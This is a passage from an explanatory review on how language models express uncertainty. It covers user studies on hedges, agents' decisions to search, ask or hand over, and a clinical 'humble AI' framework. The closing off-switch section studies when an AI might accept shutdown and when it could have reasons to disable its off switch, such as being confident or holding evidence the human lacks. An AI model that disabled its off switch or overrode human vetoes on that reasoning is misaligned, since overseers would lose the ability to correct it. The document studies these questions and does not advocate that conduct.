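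Steyvers and colleagues then used data from the same experiment to ask what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant happened to have seen "not sure" on a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" on a middling one or "sure" on a high-confidence one. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

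Accurate statements of uncertainty improved participants' beliefs about the model but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so although they could recognise a doubtful answer, they had no better one to give. In 82% of cases they gave the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

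The experiment also shows that a model can invent a reason for doubt. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. That is impossible if they are stuck together, so the hedge could mislead a reader about the physics.

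### How readers treat an answer without a hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Without special instructions, the models expressed confidence or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. When prompts asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, an average of 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge. Confident answers were right more often than hedged ones (53% against 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

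In one study, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on about 90% of confident openings and about 90% of plain ones such as "The answer is...", but looked up about 90% of hedged ones. They were divided on phrases that fell between confidence and doubt.

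Readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that never mentions confidence seems confident about everything it says. This makes missing hedges a bigger problem than the occasional "I'm certain". A developer could show readers which claims the model is sure of without adding confident phrases, by having it state those claims plainly and hedge only the rest.

### Hedges on medical questions

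*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of all four outcomes. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges. The researchers did not run this comparison for the last two rows, which come from an exploratory analysis.

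| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct decisions | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

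First-person hedges made people less keen to use the AI but did not change how trustworthy they thought it was. People who saw these hedges agreed with the AI less often and made more correct decisions, almost entirely because they did better on questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, none of them significant compared with no hedges.

The gain is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants gained by becoming more careful, since the hedges could not help them identify which answers were wrong. In the group with first-person hedges, 34% of responses to hedged answers drew on the person's own web search, compared with 23% for the other answers. Extra care helps a lot when half of the AI's answers are wrong.

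The hedges also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. With impersonal hedges, participants were correct 94.8% of the time when the AI was right and did not hedge, but only 83.1% when it was right and hedged. An AI that hedged mainly on its wrong answers would avoid much of this loss.

The group without AI did best of all, which reflects the search engine's poor accuracy. The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how accurate it would have to be to help. Without hedges, the AI raised the share of correct decisions by 10.6 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. It would have to be right about 75% of the time to break even:

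31.7 ÷ (31.7 + 10.6) ≈ 0.75

With first-person hedges, the gain was 12.3 points and the loss 16.9, so the AI would break even at about 58% accuracy. This assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate system, but they might not once they got used to it.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 said the system couldn't answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought the company wanted to avoid liability or make the system seem human. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check that answer more carefully than others.

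### After a confident error

Zhou and colleagues used a 50-round game to test what happens as people learn how reliable a model's wording is, which a single session with random hedges cannot show. In each round, players saw a question about a capital city and an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look up the correct one. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Players then saw the result. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would have earned zero points overall.

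Each version of the game had 25 new players. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong, and players made the right choice in 97% of rounds. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. In the underconfident version, it hedged five right answers in those rounds. In both of these versions, Marvin's wording matched whether it was right for the remaining 30 rounds.

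| Right choices | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident errors | 76% | 86% |
| Five needless hedges | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges hurt players more at first than confident errors did, but only the players who saw needless hedges recovered completely once the wording became accurate. Players who saw confident errors also began to misread Marvin's hedges. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the researchers' earlier test, although every hedged answer in this version was wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, which used numerical confidence, also found lasting harm from overconfidence.

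These groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to filter out people who were not trying. Real users also rarely learn right away whether an answer was correct. But the result gives developers a reason to prefer unnecessary hedging to confident errors, at least while people are forming their first impression of the model.

Correcting a mistake may not restore trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a term's courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake. Although everyone ended up with a valid timetable, participants who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. Catching the mistake did not significantly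 increase trust in the AI. The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots that hedge, because the mistake was the human adviser's and the researchers did not vary how confident the adviser sounded.

### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

Two experiments from 2026 compare ways of showing uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces. If two pieces match "the pink spiral", the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has placed the pink spiral.

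The researchers asked 210 people to take the human's role and judge whether the AI had picked the right piece. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of wrong moves, and their judgments were no better than chance. Others saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong. They accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of correct ones, which is the selective response that the third premise requires.

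No real model could aim its hedges so well, because the researchers used the answer key to place them. In a further condition, they placed the hedges where the model's own stated uncertainty was high. That signal had an AUROC of only about 0.55, and the benefit disappeared. Participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. People's ability to use a hedge therefore depends on whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. (Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' medical study as finding no gain in accuracy, but for first-person hedges that study reports a significant one.)

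The other experiment had much more discouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong. They split the people into four groups of 48. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, one saw a bar and percentage for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and one saw doubtful words shaded in red. An asterisk again marks a significant difference from the group that saw no sign of uncertainty.

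| | No display | Whole answer | Argument steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Correct decisions | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved people's decisions. Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as reliable, much as Zhou and colleagues' participants took plain statements as confident. The diagram made people check the answer less. Of those who saw it, 32% clicked a link, compared with 56% of those who saw no display, and they also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, they relied on the AI's assessment of itself instead of an independent check.

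People who saw a percentage for the whole answer reported searching the web on 51% of questions when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right. The group with no display showed no significant difference between the two cases. The percentage seems to have helped people decide when to search, but the searches did not lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

The null result may be due more to weak uncertainty signals than to careless readers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for accurate uncertainty, since real models are often overconfident. The red shading came from word probabilities, which can be low because another word would have worked just as well. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement. Still, it shows that adding today's uncertainty scores to an interface can change people's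 behaviour without improving their decisions.

### Whether users prefer confident answers

A developer might object that users prefer confident answers and would leave a hedging chatbot for a more decisive competitor. Some data on preferences support this. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to score new ones. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, followed only by the opening phrases of replies. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test of several reward models, all of which scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, the reverse of OpenAI's ranking.

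The human choices behind such models show a weaker preference. In the data sets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so these people did not favour expressions of certainty. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, so people may have rejected some hedged replies because the answers were worse, not because they were hedged.

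Research on human advisers helps show whether people dislike uncertain information or just hesitant speakers. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) had people forecast events such as sports results with help from an adviser. Participants preferred advisers who spoke confidently, but they did not think less of those who gave a probability or a range instead of a definite prediction. An adviser could say "I'm confident there is a 60% chance" and still sound competent.

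Kim and colleagues' medical study fits this distinction. "I'm not sure" lowered people's wish to use the system, while "It's not clear" did not. Participants who saw the first-person version were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations (21%, compared with 7%). But only the first-person wording clearly improved participants' decisions, so a company that chose its hedges by customer satisfaction alone would probably choose the wording that helps users less.

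The preference for confidence can also reverse once people find out about mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007), mock jurors who read testimony at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. When they learned that both witnesses had got a detail wrong, they found the one who had been unsure about that detail more credible. The jurors treated the confident witness's error as a sign of poor self-knowledge.

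Preference data usually come from people who compare two replies without later learning which was right, so the data record a first impression like the jurors' but not the reversal that followed. Chatbot users often don't find out either, because many false answers go unnoticed. A chatbot that is honest about its uncertainty is therefore more likely to win customers where errors are found quickly, as in programming, than where they are found years later or not at all.

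A developer can also train the preference out of a reward model. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that had this effect. After it, every reward model tested scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and scored hedged answers higher where it had not. That is close to what a careful user would want, but the test measured only the reward models' scores, not whether people liked the resulting chatbot.

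Another reply to the commercial objection is that a chatbot can hedge one doubtful claim and state the rest plainly. If it is writing a travel guide and is unsure of one opening time out of ten, "I'm not certain about the Monday hours" shows the reader what to check without casting doubt on the whole answer. *U-Lens* (2026) applies this approach to long answers and studies how a system can help readers find, assess and respond to the uncertain parts. But the shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment also marked individual words, and it increased readers' agreement rather than their care. A sentence that names the doubtful claim may work better than a colour scale over every word, which doesn't show what the doubt is about, but the experiment did not compare the two.

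### Precise percentages

Numbers avoid the ambiguity of "likely", but Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise figure too much, even when a model is well calibrated on average. They did not test this on users, but a reader who sees "83%" cannot tell that a reworded request might have produced "76%".

A model can also overstate its certainty more in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that, in situations where it should have been unsure, expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number from 1 to 5. A product that displayed this model's numbers would mislead people more than one that displayed its words. Training can reverse this, as the previous section showed, so developers need to test the format they intend to use.

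There is little direct evidence of overtrust. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, showing a confidence percentage for the whole answer did not increase agreement with the AI, and it made people slightly less confident in their own answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite an older study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. They also cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. That is reassuring for people who can observe a model's accuracy over time, but most people who ask a chatbot a one-off question about a drug or a contract have only its stated confidence to go on.

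### Hedges on everything

People may stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer. The best evidence that hedges have less effect when they are common comes from a comparison of languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase about certainty in each answer. In Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty, compared with only about 4% in English.

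When the researchers showed bilingual people trivia questions and the openings of AI replies, they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. They seem to have discounted the Japanese hedges as ordinary politeness. This cancelled out the benefit of the more cautious wording in Japanese, and the risk of relying on false answers remained high in all five languages. Users of a chatbot that hedged every answer in English might learn to discount its hedges in the same way.

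No experiment described here followed people for long enough to test that prediction. Kim and colleagues hedged half of all answers and still changed people's behaviour, but their experiment covered only eight questions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on health information warnings, but participants saw the warning only once. The experiment also measured how certain people felt about when to rely on a chatbot, not whether they relied on it at the right times. A warning could therefore make people feel more certain without improving their decisions.

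Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check chatbots' information before acting on it, and this had no detectable connection with how much they trusted chatbots (a correlation of 0.01). If people do check regardless of trust, a hedge could direct their checks to the answers that most need them, without lowering their trust.

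Self-reports of this kind probably overstate how much people check. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, participants said they had used the linked sources on roughly two-thirds of questions but had clicked a link on only about one-third, though some may have read just the titles. Pyae's respondents rated their satisfaction with chatbots at 4.2 out of 5 but their sense of control at 3.3. Those who checked more did not feel noticeably more in control.

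## Acting on uncertainty: searching, asking and handing over

An agent can act on its own doubts before anyone reads them. If it is unsure of a fact, it can search the web. If it is unsure what the user meant, it can ask. If it may get a risky step wrong, it can hand that step to a person. The fourth premise is that the system around the model, made up of tools, software and people, can turn uncertainty into actions like these.

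Yona and colleagues argue that awareness of uncertainty is the "control layer" for agents. Search tools solve what they call a storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact. But tools also create a control problem, because the agent needs a way to decide when to search, whether to trust a retrieved page or the model's own memory, and when to stop. Currently, the program that connects the model to its tools often makes these decisions by fixed rules, such as always searching for a certain type of question. With a reliable confidence signal, the agent could search only when the model's confidence is low, and express doubt when a page contradicts something the model has high confidence in.

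### When agents search

Final scores can hide poor decisions about when to search, since an agent gets the same credit for looking up what it already knows as for looking up what it doesn't. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how models scored without search tools on tests designed for search agents. On one, BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without search and gained 49.4 points with it. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without search and gained only 28.5 points.

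Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage needless searching. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, an agent trained this way, searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. Penalizing each tool call is not an easy fix. According to *Act Wisely* (2026), which studies agents that work with images, a large penalty suppresses necessary tool use, while a small one has little effect because the differences in reward for accuracy are much bigger. The paper proposes making the reward for using fewer tools conditional, so that the agent learns first to solve the task and then to avoid unnecessary tool use.

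Searching can also make a model less likely to admit that a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it cut correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 61% to 28%. The rate for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average.

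The same experiments show why an agent needs a rule for when to stop searching. As the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times per question, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its costs kept rising and it correctly abstained less and less often.

Some commercial models search much more selectively. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 textbook questions and 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions but only 1% of the textbook ones. Date words explain only part of this difference. Both models searched on nearly all the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but they still searched on 77–82% of the others.

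Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. On the 152 where it did not search, it chose the option "Not enough information to answer" 90 times, although it had a tool that could have found the information. When it did search, it got 38 of 39 questions right. The model seems to have had a usable signal and even expressed it, but nothing connected the signal to the search tool. (The study ran each question once, and its measure of searching was unreliable for the other two products.)

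### Retrieval triggered by doubt

An agent that searches must still choose between the search results and the model's own answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways in which tools made answers worse. In one, the model had the right value in memory, but the agent used a wrong value from a search in its calculation. In the other, the search found nothing, and the agent gave no answer where the model alone might have been right. An estimate of how likely its first answer was to be correct would give the agent some basis for keeping it.

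Guo and colleagues tested whether stated doubt can guide retrieval. When their trained model produces a flag for doubt while reasoning, a probe uses the activations around the flag to predict whether the answer will be wrong, and triggers a search if so. On their development questions, this procedure triggered searches for 576 of the trained model's 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) for the untrained model.

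They then compared several retrieval rules on 2,500 factual questions. Under each rule, the model answered once, retrieved text if the rule required it, and answered again.

| | Questions with retrieval | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 28.4% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier selective method | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Untrained model, flag | 3.5% | 20.5% |
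| Trained model, flag | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Trained model, confidence figure after the answer | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Retrieving every time helped little overall and lowered accuracy on trivia from 54.8% to 43.0%. Both trained signals gave much better results with fewer retrievals. The confidence figure did slightly better than the flag, but the test didn't measure the benefit of the flag appearing early, because every method finished a first answer before retrieving anything.

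Better choices about when to search probably account for only part of the gain. On one question set, Natural Questions, the model with the confidence figure scored 52.4%, compared with 29.2% for never retrieving, though it retrieved on only 25% of the questions. Retrieval alone could explain that 23-point difference only if it had corrected a wrong answer nearly every time it was used. The training may also have improved the model's answers or made them easier to score.

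### A rule for handing over

An agent that can make payments or delete files has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking a human. Suppose a wrong action counts as a loss of 20, a human check counts as a loss of 2, and the check always catches errors. If the agent's chance of error is *p*, its expected loss is 20*p* if it acts and 2 if it asks. The agent should therefore ask when 20*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* is above 10%.

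Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the general rule for a model that can pass its work to a stronger one. When no further work remains to be saved, it should hand over if

chance of success < *q* − γ ÷ *L*

where *q* is the chance that whoever takes over gets it right, γ is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of an error. In the example, the threshold is 1 − 2 ÷ 20, or 90%.

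Now suppose the agent states a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 15%. It calculates an expected loss from acting of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so it acts without asking. The true expected loss from acting is 20 × 0.15 = 3. Over 100 such actions, the agent expects 5 errors but makes 15, for a total loss of 300, compared with 200 if it had checked every action. The agent followed the rule correctly, but its wrong confidence led it to choose the worse option.

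Miscalibration does no damage here if it leaves the decision unchanged. An agent that states 15% when the truth is 40% still asks. But an accurate average is not enough to get the most from the rule. Suppose half of the 100 actions have a 5% chance of error and the other half 25%, which again averages 15%:

| Policy | Errors that get through | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 5% for every action, never ask | 15 | 0 | 300 |
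| State 15% for every action, always ask | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| State 5% or 25% correctly, ask on the riskier half | 2.5 | 50 | 150 |

The agent that outputs 15% every time is calibrated, like Model A, but it needs a person for every action. An agent saves human time only if its estimates separate its risky actions from its safe ones.

Shaikh proves that miscalibration limits how well such a rule can do, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule. Confident errors are the worst cases, because they are never handed over to anyone who could correct them. Shaikh also shows that an agent may do better by working a little longer before deciding whether to hand over, because the next steps can reveal whether it is on the right track. In a first test, a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one partway through did better than a system of the same cost that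 decided only after the small model had finished.

Human checks are rarely perfect, and the errors they leave add to the cost of handing over. If a check leaves 5% of the answers wrong, handing over costs 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3, so the agent should ask only when its own chance of error exceeds 15%. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, review evidence that human overseers miss errors, fail to intervene effectively and sometimes introduce mistakes of their own. They add that people can take over safely only if they know enough about the situation. If an agent asks a hurried employee to approve step 40 of a task without describing the first 39, the approval may do very little to catch errors.

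The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of an error. If a wrong action cost 200 instead of 20, a perfect check would be worthwhile at any chance of error above 1%. Few of the confidence signals described so far are accurate enough to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% one, so it may be safer to require a check every time when errors are very costly.

### How often agents ask, and when

Deployed agents do stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

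Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The counts can't be used to determine whether Claude stops when it should, because they leave out the times it should have asked and didn't.

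In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That suggests most mistakes can be undone, though 0.8% is about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell whether some were simulated.

Experiments that deliberately leave information out of tasks give a better idea of whether agents ask when they should. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 such sessions per model on simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, a wrong assumption could already have affected much of the work.

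In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured more directly when agents ask questions and what they ask about. They removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, was about "quick" pit stops but didn't define "quick". The agents could question a language model simulating a human, which supplied a missing detail only when asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for the missing ones.

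| | Completed, all details given | Completed, had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
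| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models could do most of the work but often did not ask for the information they needed. GPT-5.4 asked about few of the gaps and made assumptions about the rest. Gemini resolved more of the gaps on the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

The test is harsh because an agent fails if it misses a single detail. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only about 14% of the time. In real tasks, a reasonable guess is often good enough, and a colleague might volunteer a detail the agent forgot to ask for. Still, many gaps appear only while the agent is working. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database but 11% when it had only the written instructions, so requiring agents to ask all their questions at the start would not solve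 the problem.

Training can help models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. The model became better at asking and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

### "Humble AI" in the clinic

BODHI, a framework for AI systems that help clinicians, shows how a system might be built around stating its doubts. An international team led by MIT researchers designed it. In *Beyond overconfidence*, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues base it on two principles, humility and curiosity. Curiosity should lead a system to explore what is uncertain about a diagnosis.

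MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a module called the Epistemic Virtue Score, which has the model assess its own certainty, allowing for the complexity of the case. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause and flag the mismatch. It can then request a test or part of the patient's history that would resolve the doubt, or recommend a specialist. Unlike a bare confidence score such as 60%, each of these responses gives the clinician something to do.

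The evidence so far comes from written cases. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the team tested BODHI on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, with 1,000 clinical cases. GPT-4o-mini never asked for more details on its own, but with BODHI it paused in 735 cases, often to flag missing information.

So the framework can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But the number of pauses does not show whether those 735 cases were the ones that needed more information, or whether answers to the model's questions would have improved the diagnosis. Pausing in nearly three-quarters of cases would also take up a lot of clinicians' time, and they might start to dismiss the requests.

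Hospital use is still being planned and developed. When the framework was announced in March 2026, the team was working to build it into systems based on MIMIC, a large database of hospital records, and to introduce it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. Its use for X-rays and emergency treatment was only a suggestion. A useful trial would compare patients' diagnoses with and without the framework and record how often clinicians followed up a request and what they learned from it.

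### Doubt about what people want

A clinical system that requests a blood test is uncertain about a fact. An agent can also be uncertain about what its user wants, even when it has every relevant fact. If told to clear disk space, it may be certain that a folder holds old photographs but have no idea whether the owner would mind losing them. Searching the web will not settle that, and a model with perfectly calibrated factual answers could still delete the folder.

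*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this kind of doubt could give an AI a reason to accept human control. In the model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot tries to maximise *U* but does not know what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

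Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which:

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Wait for the person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person vetoes the action only when it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working, which equals the loss that the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting if the person always chooses correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. The person's decision is useful information about what they want.

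The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should still wait if the person errs less than 40% of the time, which is how often the robot's own best guess is wrong. More generally, when gains and losses are equal, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

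The incentive also fades as the robot becomes more certain:

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, person never errs | Gain from waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right would lose value by waiting for a person who errs one time in ten. If its certainty is justified, acting alone is better for that person on average. If its true chance of being right is only 60%, acting alone gives up a gain of 3 and skips the check that could have exposed the mistake. The robot is overconfident in the same way as the agent that states a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 15%, but the robot may also disable the means of stopping it.

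*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much doubt defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, which also supports calibration.

The original game's assumptions may also be wrong. It assumes that the person knows how good the action is, but real people often know less than the AI about some things and more about others. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can then have new reasons to disable its off switch. For example, it may have evidence that an alarming action is safe and expect someone who hasn't seen that evidence to veto the action. The original game also assumes that the person's veto is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants.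 Its designers acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

The robot's list of possible human aims may also be wrong. If every aim on the list leaves out privacy, the robot can become certain that publishing someone's medical records is good without having learned what that person cares about.

Later work tries to make an agent's acceptance of shutdown depend less on such calculations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions to the game. The goal is an agent that people can switch off, that neither blocks nor provokes its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job. The paper requires the agent's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its other preferences.

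These are all mathematical models, and developers don't build today's language-model agents to calculate the value of a human veto. An agent may ask for approval because its training rewarded asking, or because its software blocks a payment until someone approves it. Such a block still works when the agent is confident, which is when the off-switch argument gives the least protection.
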